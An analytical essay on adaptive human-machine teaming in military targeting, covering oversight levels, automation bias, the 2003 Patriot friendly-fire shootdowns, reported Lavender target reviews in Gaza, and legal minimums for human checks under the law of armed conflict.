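# Adaptive human-machine teaming in military targeting: changing the level of human oversight with the condition of system and operator

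## The targeting cycle, levels of human oversight and what "adaptive" means

In adaptive human-machine teaming for military targeting, people check more or less of an AI system's work as conditions change during an operation. Armed forces reportedly use AI systems to find possible targets in sensor data, rank them and suggest how to attack them. A human can verify each of those outputs or only the final one. Checks take time, which an enemy can use to move or to shoot first, but an error that nobody catches can kill civilians or friendly troops. Under a fixed allocation, the division of tasks between human and machine is set in advance and stays the same whatever the conditions. Under an adaptive allocation, part of the division depends on estimates that people or software make in the field of how reliable the system is on the imagery at hand, what state the analyst is in and how much risk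 of error the commander accepts.

### One vehicle, from satellite image to strike

Militaries describe targeting as a cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the effect of an attack. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published versions into four phases: a force sets its goals, identifies targets and the means to attack them, executes the mission, and assesses the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. For targets that appear during an operation, US doctrine has a more detailed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, most of which falls within their execution phase.

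The time available for the targeting cycle depends on when the target is identified. In deliberate targeting, a staff anticipates targets and assigns resources to them, usually 24 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting happens during current operations and deals with targets that nobody planned for or that sensors have only just detected. A deliberate target can become a dynamic one. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff from the US Army War College, gives the example of a vehicle that planners located two days ago. It has probably moved since, so it comes off the deliberate list and someone has to find it again under time pressure.

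Suppose a satellite photographs a road junction and the image shows a vehicle half under trees. A deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple computing units whose settings come from training on labelled examples, processes the image. It marks an area and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each type of target in its training set. The scores usually come from a final function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each raw output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one and look like probabilities. This calculation does not guarantee that outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct eight times in ten.

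In the find step, the software alerts an analyst if the score for "tank" is high. Fixing the vehicle means pinning down its position, and tracking means keeping that position current while it moves. AI can assist with all three steps by scanning sensor feeds continuously without tiring. Some errors, such as labelling a T-72 tank as a T-90, may change little, but labelling a farm lorry as a tank starts a process that could end in a strike on civilians. A tank that the network misses produces no alert, so no amount of human checking of the system's outputs will find it. Lowrance and colleagues see only one remedy, which is for analysts to look through raw imagery from time to time without any cue from the software.

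In the target step, the staff must first match the vehicle with an effect (destroy, disrupt or neutralise) and with the unit best placed to produce it. When there are many targets and few munitions, this is an optimisation problem that software can solve quickly. The next task is clearance, which means checking whether the fire will endanger friendly troops, aircraft in the same airspace, or civilians. The US Army's artillery data system can already compare a fire mission with boundaries that planners drew beforehand. Leaders typically still confirm with the airspace managers, which Lowrance and colleagues attribute to doubts about whether the system's information is up to date. Finally, an officer in the fires cell, the staff section that runs artillery and other strikes, validates the target and authorises the attack. In Lowrance and colleagues' scheme, a human always makes this last decision.

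A weapon then engages the vehicle, and analysts assess the damage, perhaps with software that helps to compile the damage report.

If an analyst must re-inspect every detection, targeting can go no faster than the analyst. Lowrance and colleagues imagine satellites that scan the area around an enemy base and software that turns the data into thousands of candidate targets within seconds. These candidates must then wait for the analyst, which lengthens the time between detection and strike. This delay is the main argument for letting some detections through unchecked. The argument depends on a forecast about large wars between well-equipped armies, which the United States has not fought recently, and its proponents had not yet run an experiment when they made it.

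### Errors that pass through a person and errors that do not

In the vehicle case, every machine output goes to a person before any force is used, so the software is a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun write that such systems can describe (there is a vehicle here), forecast (it will reach the bridge within the hour) and recommend (attack it with this munition). Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it uses target profiles that people defined in advance to identify and select targets, and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapon systems.

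Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon classifies a farm lorry as a tank, it attacks the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person still has to accept the output and act on it. The safeguards therefore differ. Blanchard and Bruun find that most effort for autonomous weapons goes into limits that people set before launch (types of target, area, duration) and ways for a supervisor to intervene. Decision support relies on users being able to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

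That second safeguard depends on how well the person reviews the system's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the reviewer into what Blanchard and Bruun call a passive approver, and the indirect path then differs little from the direct one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about systems that nominate targets. Its best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli database that, according to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, gives individuals a risk score based on phone records, social media connections and changes of residence, and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. Israel states that a human operator must always approve a lethal strike. Whether that approval amounts to a judgement depends on how the operator uses the system, which the word "support"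 does not specify.

The same hardware can also fall on either side of the line. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Wood and colleagues describe a case more relevant to adaptive arrangements. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone complete its attack if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A drone that does so is remotely piloted for most of its flight and autonomous at the end. Enemy jamming changes the level of human oversight mid-mission, though the operators accepted that possibility before launch.

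### Which loop, and which step

Discussions of human control mostly use two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the process waits for their decision, and "on the loop" if it continues unless they intervene. A British discussion card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, adds over the loop (strategic oversight without fine control), beside it (a working partnership), out of it, and after it (review once the operation has ended). The card was developed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to start discussion among Ministry of Defence project teams. It is not doctrine, and according to the card, the loop terms are not doctrine in Britain or the United States either.

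The card is most useful for explaining why the phrases mislead. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft again and calculates an intercept. A human is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target.

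The vehicle at the road junction raises the same difficulty. Software might find, fix and track it, pair it with a rocket battery and clear the airspace before an officer approves the strike. A human is then in the loop at authorisation. At detection, an analyst may be on the loop, watching the feed with the power to stop the process, or there may be nobody. Another force might have a person verify each of those steps. Both forces could truthfully report a human in the loop, but only the second would meet the card's own definition, which requires human input at every stage. Anyone who reviews such a claim needs to know which step it refers to and whether the process waits for human input at that step.

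According to the card, human involvement can also change during an operation, which makes fixed labels even less useful. If detections need a second look in the afternoon but not in the morning, no single label describes the whole day. A quantity that can rise and fall works better. The oversight level is the number of steps in the cycle that a human must check before the process may continue, together with how thoroughly the human must check them. The definition includes thoroughness because a glance at a cropped thumbnail and ten minutes with the full image both formally count as a check.

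### Levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than AI in targeting. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history by researchers who took part in it, begins with Paul Fitts, whose 1951 list set out what humans do better and what machines do better. Designers who worked from such lists divided the tasks between human and machine only once. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field a scale of ten levels, from the human doing everything to the computer acting alone. In the version that later authors usually reprint, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. These two levels correspond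 roughly to having a human in the loop and on the loop, respectively.

A single number for a whole system, however, doesn't show how automation differs between stages of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore gave each stage (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) its own level. The vehicle could then be described as having "high automation in scanning and classifying, software proposes and officer chooses in pairing, none in authorisation", which can be written into a specification and tested. They also cautioned that automation changes what people do as well as taking tasks off them. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, give one reason. The agent that performs a task, the agent responsible for its outcome and the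 agent with authority to change how the work proceeds can all be different, and when they are, someone has to do extra monitoring and coordinating. An officer who answers for a detection that software made takes on this kind of extra work.

The next development, which came largely from aviation, was to let the level of human oversight change while people work. In the 1980s several researchers, including Hancock and Parasuraman, proposed that the division of tasks should change with the demands of the moment. The US Navy funded experiments on "intelligent cockpits", and later the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate project let Apache helicopter pilots reassign flight tasks between themselves and the automation.

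Hancock and colleagues, who had advocated adaptive systems for decades, report that in experiments these systems at least partly relieved uneven workload, complacency and poor situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on). Feigh and colleagues, writing at about the same time, described most adaptive systems as experimental rather than practical, because software had difficulty determining the user's state and needs. Later work is more favourable. *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis written with industry in mind, finds reliable reductions in workload and moderate gains in performance. Much of the older research concerns cockpits, and it is unclear how far it applies to an analyst who judges images of possible targets.

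### Who moves the level

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, distinguishes three arrangements by what triggers the automation.

- Static automation keeps a set division of tasks. An autopilot is static in this sense even though the pilot can switch it on and off, because its level does not respond to workload or performance.
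- In adaptable automation the human adjusts the level, for example by taking on more manual control in one phase of flight and less in another. The drawback is that adjusting is itself a task, and it tends to fall due when the pilot is busiest.
- In adaptive automation the system makes the adjustment, on the basis of physiological sensors or of facts about the mission and the pilot's performance.

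Feigh and colleagues trace the distinction between adaptable and adaptive to a 1994 work by Opperman. In targeting, teaming is adaptable if a human changes the division of tasks and adaptive if the system does. If a fires officer notices a run of bad detections and orders an analyst to verify every detection from then on, the teaming is adaptable. If software imposes the same requirement when confidence scores drop, it is adaptive. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that combines the two, in which a commander sets a risk tolerance and software then picks the oversight level for each target.

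Many authors use "adaptive" for both. Feigh and colleagues do so openly in their framework, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "flexible autonomy" as the common term. The distinction still matters to someone who has to approve an arrangement, because it determines whether a named person chose the lower level of checking or only approved a rule that led to it.

Adaptive automation in aviation can be a misleading model for targeting. In a cockpit, the automation typically does more when the pilot is overloaded, because its purpose is to relieve the pilot. An image analyst who reviews detections is there to catch the machine's errors. When the analyst is exhausted, the review is less reliable, but the detections are no more accurate than before. Passing more of them through unchecked would relieve the analyst but put people near the target at greater risk. An adaptive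 arrangement for targeting therefore has to estimate the analyst's condition and the system's accuracy separately.

### Two risk profiles and the conditions that move them

The system risk profile is a current estimate of how likely the system is to err on this task in these conditions, and what the consequences would be. The operator risk profile is a current estimate of how likely a human reviewer is to miss an error or make one, given their training, workload and fatigue, and the time and information they have. Both are working labels, not standard terms.

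Terminology in the field is unsettled. Lowrance and colleagues use "AI confidence" and the "commander's risk tolerance". AI confidence is narrower than a system risk profile, because a confidence score does not measure consequences and may be wrong about likelihood. Risk tolerance is a different kind of quantity. It is how much risk of error a commander will accept for a mission, and raising it does not make any error less likely. Aviation researchers use "operator functional state", which they usually infer from brain, heart and eye signals. That term covers fatigue and workload well but leaves out whether the analyst has ever seen this type of vehicle. "Competence", in its ordinary sense, covers training and skill but not how rested the analyst is. The term "teaming" is also unsettled. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership that pursues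 a shared objective through interaction and communication, and lists human-machine collaboration, human-autonomy teaming, human-AI teaming and several more as neighbouring concepts with somewhat different amounts of autonomy.

Feigh and colleagues sort the triggers for adaptive systems, which can set off a change of level, into five kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the vehicle.

| Kind of condition | Example from Feigh and colleagues | Example for the vehicle |
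|---|---|---|
| System | A car's steering response changes with speed | Confidence scores for this sensor drop below their usual range |
| Operator | Software estimates workload from brain signals, or the operator simply asks | An analyst late in a long shift requests a second reviewer |
| Task or mission | A phase of the mission ends | The fighting moves from open country into a town |
| Environment | A wind turbine turns its blades out of a dangerous wind | Snow covers vehicles that the training images showed in summer |
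| Time and place | An aircraft comes within ten miles of its descent point | The vehicle crosses a line that planners drew around a hospital |

The kinds overlap in practice. Snow is part of the environment, but it enters through the system risk profile because it makes the classifier less reliable. A sudden queue of detections is part of the task, but it raises the operator risk profile because the operator has less time for each image. Moving into a town affects the consequence of an error more than its likelihood, and it may also lead the commander to accept less risk.

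Adaptive systems also need triggers for ending an adaptation. Feigh and colleagues note that earlier research focused more on when to start an adaptation than on how long it should last and when it should end, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements had already contributed to aviation accidents. If snow prompted an extra check on every detection, someone has to decide in advance what would justify dropping that check, such as a clear forecast, a thaw, or a run of correct detections on images containing snow.

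## Deciding whether a fixed division of roles is adequate

Any mechanism that raises and lowers the level of checking takes work to build, learn and maintain. A force can avoid that work by keeping to one level. In the simplest fixed schemes, a human is either in the loop for every output or on the loop throughout.

If people check every output, a queue forms or reviews become hurried when too many arrive at once. Supervision creates no queue, but it relies on someone noticing a rare error among many correct outputs and stopping it in time. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in US Army air defence, considers people very poor at this. A general who asked him for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervisors have little to do from moment to moment and a growing number of status indications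 to watch. When something goes wrong, they notice late and then need time to work out what is happening.

### A queue of 1,000 detections

In an invented example, software produces 1,000 detections within seconds. Ten analysts re-inspect them at one minute per detection, and three officers then decide whether to authorise an attack, at two minutes per decision. Re-inspecting every detection takes the analysts 100 minutes. If a rule lets 70% of the detections skip re-inspection, the analysts finish the remaining 300 in 30 minutes.

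Skipping re-inspection cuts the analysts' queue by 70 minutes, but the officers finish only about one minute earlier. If the analysts reject none of the 1,000 detections, all of them still reach the officers, who need 2,000 minutes to decide them, or about 11 hours when the work is split among three people. The officers also don't have to wait for the analysts to finish the batch. Ten analysts pass on ten detections a minute, while three officers can decide only three cases every two minutes, so the officers have cases waiting from the first minute under either arrangement.

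In practice analysts would reject some detections, which makes the rule look worse. Every false detection that skips re-inspection takes two minutes of an officer's time and lengthens the final queue by 40 seconds. If 35 of the 700 skipped detections are false, the officers finish about 23 minutes later than they would have if analysts had removed those 35.

The delay moves to the last step unless that step changes too. Lowrance and colleagues foresee this bottleneck and propose giving more officers the authority to decide and letting a busy fires cell divert targets to any echelon that shares responsibility for the area. In the invented case, the cell has three officers and would need 20 to keep pace with the ten analysts. The force could also send fewer targets forward or spend less time on each. At 20 seconds per target, the three officers would finish in under two hours, but a flow chart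 of the process would not show the change.

Fixed checks can provide some of the benefit people expect from adaptive checking. For example, staff can move a rocket launcher that is about to fire to the front of both queues, so that it gets the same checks as everything else without having to wait its turn.

An adaptive rule can also aim to improve accuracy without changing the total time. If the ten analysts still have 100 minutes, passing 700 detections unchecked leaves 3 minutes 20 seconds for each of the other 300. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 detections are false, that a one-minute check catches 80% of the false ones, and that the longer check catches 95%. Checking everything then sends 20 errors on to the officers. The selective rule sends on every error among the 700, plus 5% of the errors among the 300. It does better only if the 700 contain fewer than 16 errors, an error rate of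 about 2.3%, compared with 10% for the whole batch. If the confidence scores are unrelated to errors, the 700 will contain about 70, and the selective rule will send on more than three times as many errors as the fixed one. The fixed check is therefore safer unless there is evidence that the scores separate good detections from bad ones in the conditions at hand.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system provides evidence on both fixed schemes and on switching between them. The operator is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and only on the loop in its automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told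 crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to work through each step. The Army regarded the results as a success and kept relying on the mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas assigned to Patriot, and the task force concluded that they destroyed eight and probably the ninth. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

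The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, describes the events. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system had sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and had received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

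People launched that missile, so the Tornado is a poor example of a machine firing on its own. It shows reviewers accepting a wrong classification within the time they had. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, among them the following:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
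- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.

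The board called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning cut off from headquarters. US Central Command gave a shorter explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding no negligence by the Patriot crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley recounts that radar interference later produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion level, meaning only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic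 missile, but the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position and found a US Navy F/A-18. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and based on hindsight.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. The restriction did no harm in that war because no more missiles came.

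The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating setting did not match the conditions. The protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, both of which would suit a heavy missile attack. The campaign instead brought nine missile engagements among some 41,000 friendly sorties. The two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, and the board points out that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so errors were extremely rare by that measure. But real targets were rare too, so the two errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). With the same software and crews, a much larger share of engagements would have been correct in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly flights.

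This is good evidence that one level of automation can suit one mix of traffic and fail in another, but weaker evidence of what would have saved the aircraft. The board said the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, and several of the known causes, such as the faulty IFF and the missing communications, were unrelated to how checks were divided between the crew and the system. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues against ending an investigation at the operator, because the design of the system and the organisation around it shape the operator's decisions. Earlier tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but Hawley reported in 2007 that the crews' training did not include this finding. A crew that knew of the weakness might have held fire even with the system in the same mode.

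The board asked for more operator involvement in general, which is a different fixed setting rather than a level of control that changes with conditions. Patriot also shot down the F/A-18 after commanders had changed the procedure during the war, so anyone who cites Patriot in favour of adaptive teaming has to explain that loss too.

Mistaken identity in air defence has also persisted beyond the software of 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) covers this incident and three others, all of which Navy officials called preventable despite the pressure of operations.

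### Reported approvals in Gaza

In Gaza, the reported failure is in the other fixed scheme, where a human approves every target. Israel's military had deliberately increased the supply of targets. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, quote Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's chief of staff, who said in 2022 that a division he had set up three years earlier now identified as many targets in a month as the military had once identified in a year. He also compared fewer than 300 targets in Lebanon in 2006 with thousands later. If the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, a twelvefold increase in targets leaves a twelfth as much time to review each one.

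In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call what Israeli intelligence officers had told him about Lavender, a database that flags individuals as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions.

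The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is. They conflict less on the review than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Anonymous testimony cannot establish how common such short reviews were. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief presents the reporting as a case of operators approving lists they could not assess at the required pace, but it adds no independent evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution more generally that people without privileged access can rarely tell what part such a system played in a particular use of force.

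If the testimony is accurate, a force can keep a human at a fixed step while the check at that step shrinks to almost nothing. The testimony can't show that the fixed scheme caused this, because a command that wanted targets quickly could also have lowered the oversight level under an adaptive scheme, which would have given it a procedure for doing so. The reporting also gives little evidence on whether longer reviews would have helped. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a cropped image does not contain a tank. But a judgement that someone belongs to an armed group rests on phone records, contacts and other intelligence, and a reviewer who sees only a name and a score could learn no more in an hour than in twenty seconds.

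The Cipher Brief article argues from such cases that, in general, there is little point in using a machine if a human redoes its work, and little point in having the human if not. This dilemma applies less well to image detection, where an analyst can verify the output fully and still save a great deal of work, because confirming a vehicle at known coordinates takes a minute while finding it in a large area might take days. The dilemma is much harder to avoid for scores like Lavender's, where verification needs the same records as the original assessment.

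### The case for leaving roles fixed

The most obvious reason to keep one arrangement is that it is predictable. Testers can put a single procedure through many trials, and everyone who later handles a target knows which checks it has passed. The controller proposed by Lowrance and colleagues can send each target through any of three processes, so testers have to examine three procedures and six possible switches between them, and an officer who receives a target has to find out how much checking it had. These are real disadvantages, but the results of a fixed procedure also vary, as Patriot's performance with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights shows. Whoever approves a fixed scheme still needs to know how often people will be wrong when the weather, the terrain or the traffic changes.

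Crews also need less training for one procedure than for several, and the Patriot record strongly supports this argument for fixed roles. The Army's own inquiry, which Hawley quotes, considered the system too lethal for crews with so little training. By 2017 the Army had added misidentification incidents to the curriculum, but Hawley found that courses were not substantially longer and that crews still left their posts before they were proficient. A service that cannot train people for one level of automation should not field three. This argument can be answered only partly. Simple training was among the causes of the Patriot failures, because crews who had drilled one routine had little practice in doubting it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentration on ballistic missiles had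 also eroded some of the skills officers need to keep track of other aircraft. Supervisors need practice with confusing cases under any scheme, so part of the training for an adaptive arrangement is needed anyway.

Fixed roles also make responsibility easier to trace, because an investigator can look up who was supposed to check the target. When the level of oversight changes, several people may share responsibility, including the commander who set the risk tolerance, the designers of the rule and the analyst who never saw the image because the rule let it pass. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case faced a reprimand over an order whose effect he had not understood. But knowing who was assigned to check a target may not settle who is to blame. If the reports from Gaza are right, officers approved targets that they had no means of judging, and The Cipher Brief article argues that responsibility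 in such cases lies more heavily with the people who decided what the system could do. An adaptive arrangement at least requires someone to write down who may lower the level and on what grounds. Whether that makes blame clearer depends on how well the force keeps the records.

The objection to adaptive teaming with the most direct evidence is mode confusion, in which a person acts on a wrong belief about the machine's current setting. The order to bring launchers to ready was harmless in one configuration and fatal in the other. A system with a single configuration cannot fail this way, but Patriot needed both of its modes, because crews could not handle ballistic missiles in semi-automatic mode and automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. Its arrangements also changed twice in a campaign of about 30 days, in response to accidents, and nobody appears to have rehearsed the changes.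 Commanders will probably alter a fixed scheme once it causes a fatal accident, so the choice may be between changes that crews have practised and changes that a headquarters improvises overnight. Practised changes can also confuse people, so this argument only weakens the objection.

The last argument for a fixed division is that commanders under pressure may misuse an adjustable one. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a commander might accept more risk when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. At such moments people are frightened and hurried, and a mistaken strike may land on their own side. A commander who can adjust the risk tolerance will be tempted to raise it, which a fixed division prevents. But the pressure remains under a fixed division, and it shortens the checks without leaving a record, from two minutes to 20 seconds in the invented queue. Superiors and investigators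 can see a formal change of level, and can forbid or reverse it. That doesn't protect the people near the target that day, though, and a force that expects its commanders to misuse an adjustable risk tolerance should not give them one for decisions about human life.

These replies justify adaptive checking only for tasks in which conditions vary and someone can measure how. A force also has a third option, which enthusiasts for speed tend to overlook. It can keep a full human check and restrict what enters the queue by limiting the area, the types of target or the number of detections per hour. The Cipher Brief article generally favours faster decisions, but it accepts slowing the system or narrowing its scope as one way to make review genuine.

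### A test for a particular task

Whether a fixed division of roles is adequate is a separate decision for each step of the targeting cycle. For example, a force might need variable checking of detections but fixed checking of every later step. Four features of a step matter most to the decision.

| Feature | A fixed scheme is inadequate when | A fixed scheme is the better choice when |
|---|---|---|
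| Error rate | It changes with season, terrain or the mix of traffic, and staff can measure the change before they act on the output | It is stable, or it changes in ways that nobody can detect in time |
| Load | Peaks exceed what reviewers can check, at the step that sets the pace of the whole process | Reviewers can cope with the peak, or the force can cap what enters the queue |
| Time pressure | Some targets leave time for a full check and others do not | Every target leaves time for a full check |
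| Civilian presence | It changes during the operation, and the fixed level is strict enough only for empty ground | It is high or unknown throughout, which calls for a full check every time |

Load is the easiest feature to test, so it makes sense to start there. Ten analysts who each take one minute per detection can check 600 detections an hour. If the worst hour on record had 400, they can check everything with a third of their time to spare, and an adaptive rule would add risk for no gain. If the worst hour had 2,000, the planner should find out whether a later step is even slower. In the queue above, a later step was slower, so changing re-inspection would not have made the strikes noticeably faster.

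The next step depends on the error rate, and in the invented case the threshold was about 2.3%. A planner who wants to let some detections pass unchecked needs recent results from similar conditions, with enough checked cases to show that those detections are much more accurate than the rest. Without such results for a new sensor or theatre, the force should check every detection and accept the queue, or narrow the search.

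Short decision time can be a reason for fewer checks even when the presence of civilians is a reason for more. For example, a mobile launcher parked in a town may leave five minutes for a decision while hundreds of people live around it. A rule that averages the two factors could produce a moderate level of checking that suits neither. In this case, the planner should keep the full check because civilians are present, even if the launcher gets away.

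A fixed division of roles is clearly adequate when a staff draws up a list of buildings three days before an operation in a town. The staff has time to check every entry, the workload is known, and civilians are present throughout. A fixed division is inadequate for defence against ballistic missiles, because operators have no time to approve each engagement during a salvo but must do so when many friendly aircraft are in the air. It is also inadequate for detecting vehicles in satellite images of a front that crosses farmland and towns, as autumn turns to winter, provided that someone keeps measuring how often the software is wrong.

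## Setting the limits that no change of conditions may move

The search for vehicles across farmland and towns may justify varying the checks. Before anyone writes the rule for varying them, someone has to decide which checks it may never remove. These checks make up the oversight minimum and come from law, national policy or a commander's orders.

The minimum level of human oversight has to be set first, so that some options are ruled out before software weighs urgency against the risk of error. Suppose there is no minimum, and for each detection the software compares the expected harm of skipping a check with the harm from the delay if the check is done. With a 2% chance of error and a harm of 100 on some agreed scale, the expected harm of skipping is 2. If the harm from the delay is 1, an analyst looks at the image. If an enemy launcher is about to fire and the harm from the delay is 3,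 the software skips the check. However large a number the designers assign to a civilian death, a high enough estimate of urgency will outweigh it, and the people making that estimate may be frightened.

The minimum also determines how much time adaptation can save. The officers' final decision set the pace in the queue of 1,000 detections. If the minimum includes that decision, a planner who sets the minimum late may find that the adaptive part of the system saves no time.

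A minimum that only requires a human to approve each target is too weak, because the 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described would satisfy it. A usable minimum specifies what the reviewer must see, what question they must answer, and what happens if there is no time to answer it. For attacks on the ground, the default should be to delay the attack.

### What the law of armed conflict leaves to people

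The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, gives those who plan or order an attack duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Among treaties, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out these duties most fully. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but customary law binds them to the core of these duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), places the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Neither text specifies how many checks are needed, so a planner has to work out which steps each duty requires under all conditions.

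Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat them as one. The duty concerns attacks, so it does not oblige an analyst to look at all 1,000 detections in a batch. On a cautious reading, though, it requires a person to establish from the evidence, and not from a confidence score alone, that an object is a military objective before force is used against it. An adaptive rule can move this check to a different step or add a second reviewer when there is snow, but it can't let a target reach the launcher before a person has checked it.

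How much evidence the reviewer needs depends on the target. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, from objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but had returned to civilian use before the strike. A good image can establish that a vehicle is a tank but not that a lorry is carrying ammunition today, so the minimum evidence for lorries has to include recent information about what they are doing.

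Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A classifier measures neither quantity. Its score for "tank" may be 0.99 while twenty people are standing near it, and the value of destroying the tank depends on what the commander is trying to do at the time. Software can estimate how many people are nearby and how far fragments will fly, but someone who knows the purpose of the operation still has to judge whether the harm is excessive, using a current estimate of who is there. The adaptive rule may change how much help that person gets, but it should not remove the need for their judgement.

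The commander's risk tolerance needs a ceiling because a risk that may look small for one strike adds up over many. If a commander accepts a 3% chance that each target is really a farm lorry with four civilians in it, the force should expect to hit three lorries over 100 strikes and, if everyone aboard dies, to kill twelve civilians. Lawyers may count those deaths under proportionality or under the duty to verify targets, but whoever approves the tolerance should see the expected number of deaths as well as the percentage.

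The duty to take precautions is the hardest for an adaptive rule to meet, because the protocol obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the rule skips a check while an analyst is free to do it, a lawyer can reasonably ask why the force omitted it. The best reply is that reviewers' time is scarce and went to more doubtful detections. That reply holds only if choosing detections this way catches more errors overall, which in the invented queue required fewer than 16 errors among the 700 detections that skipped re-inspection. It fails once the queue is empty, so the minimum should require the check whenever someone is free to do it.

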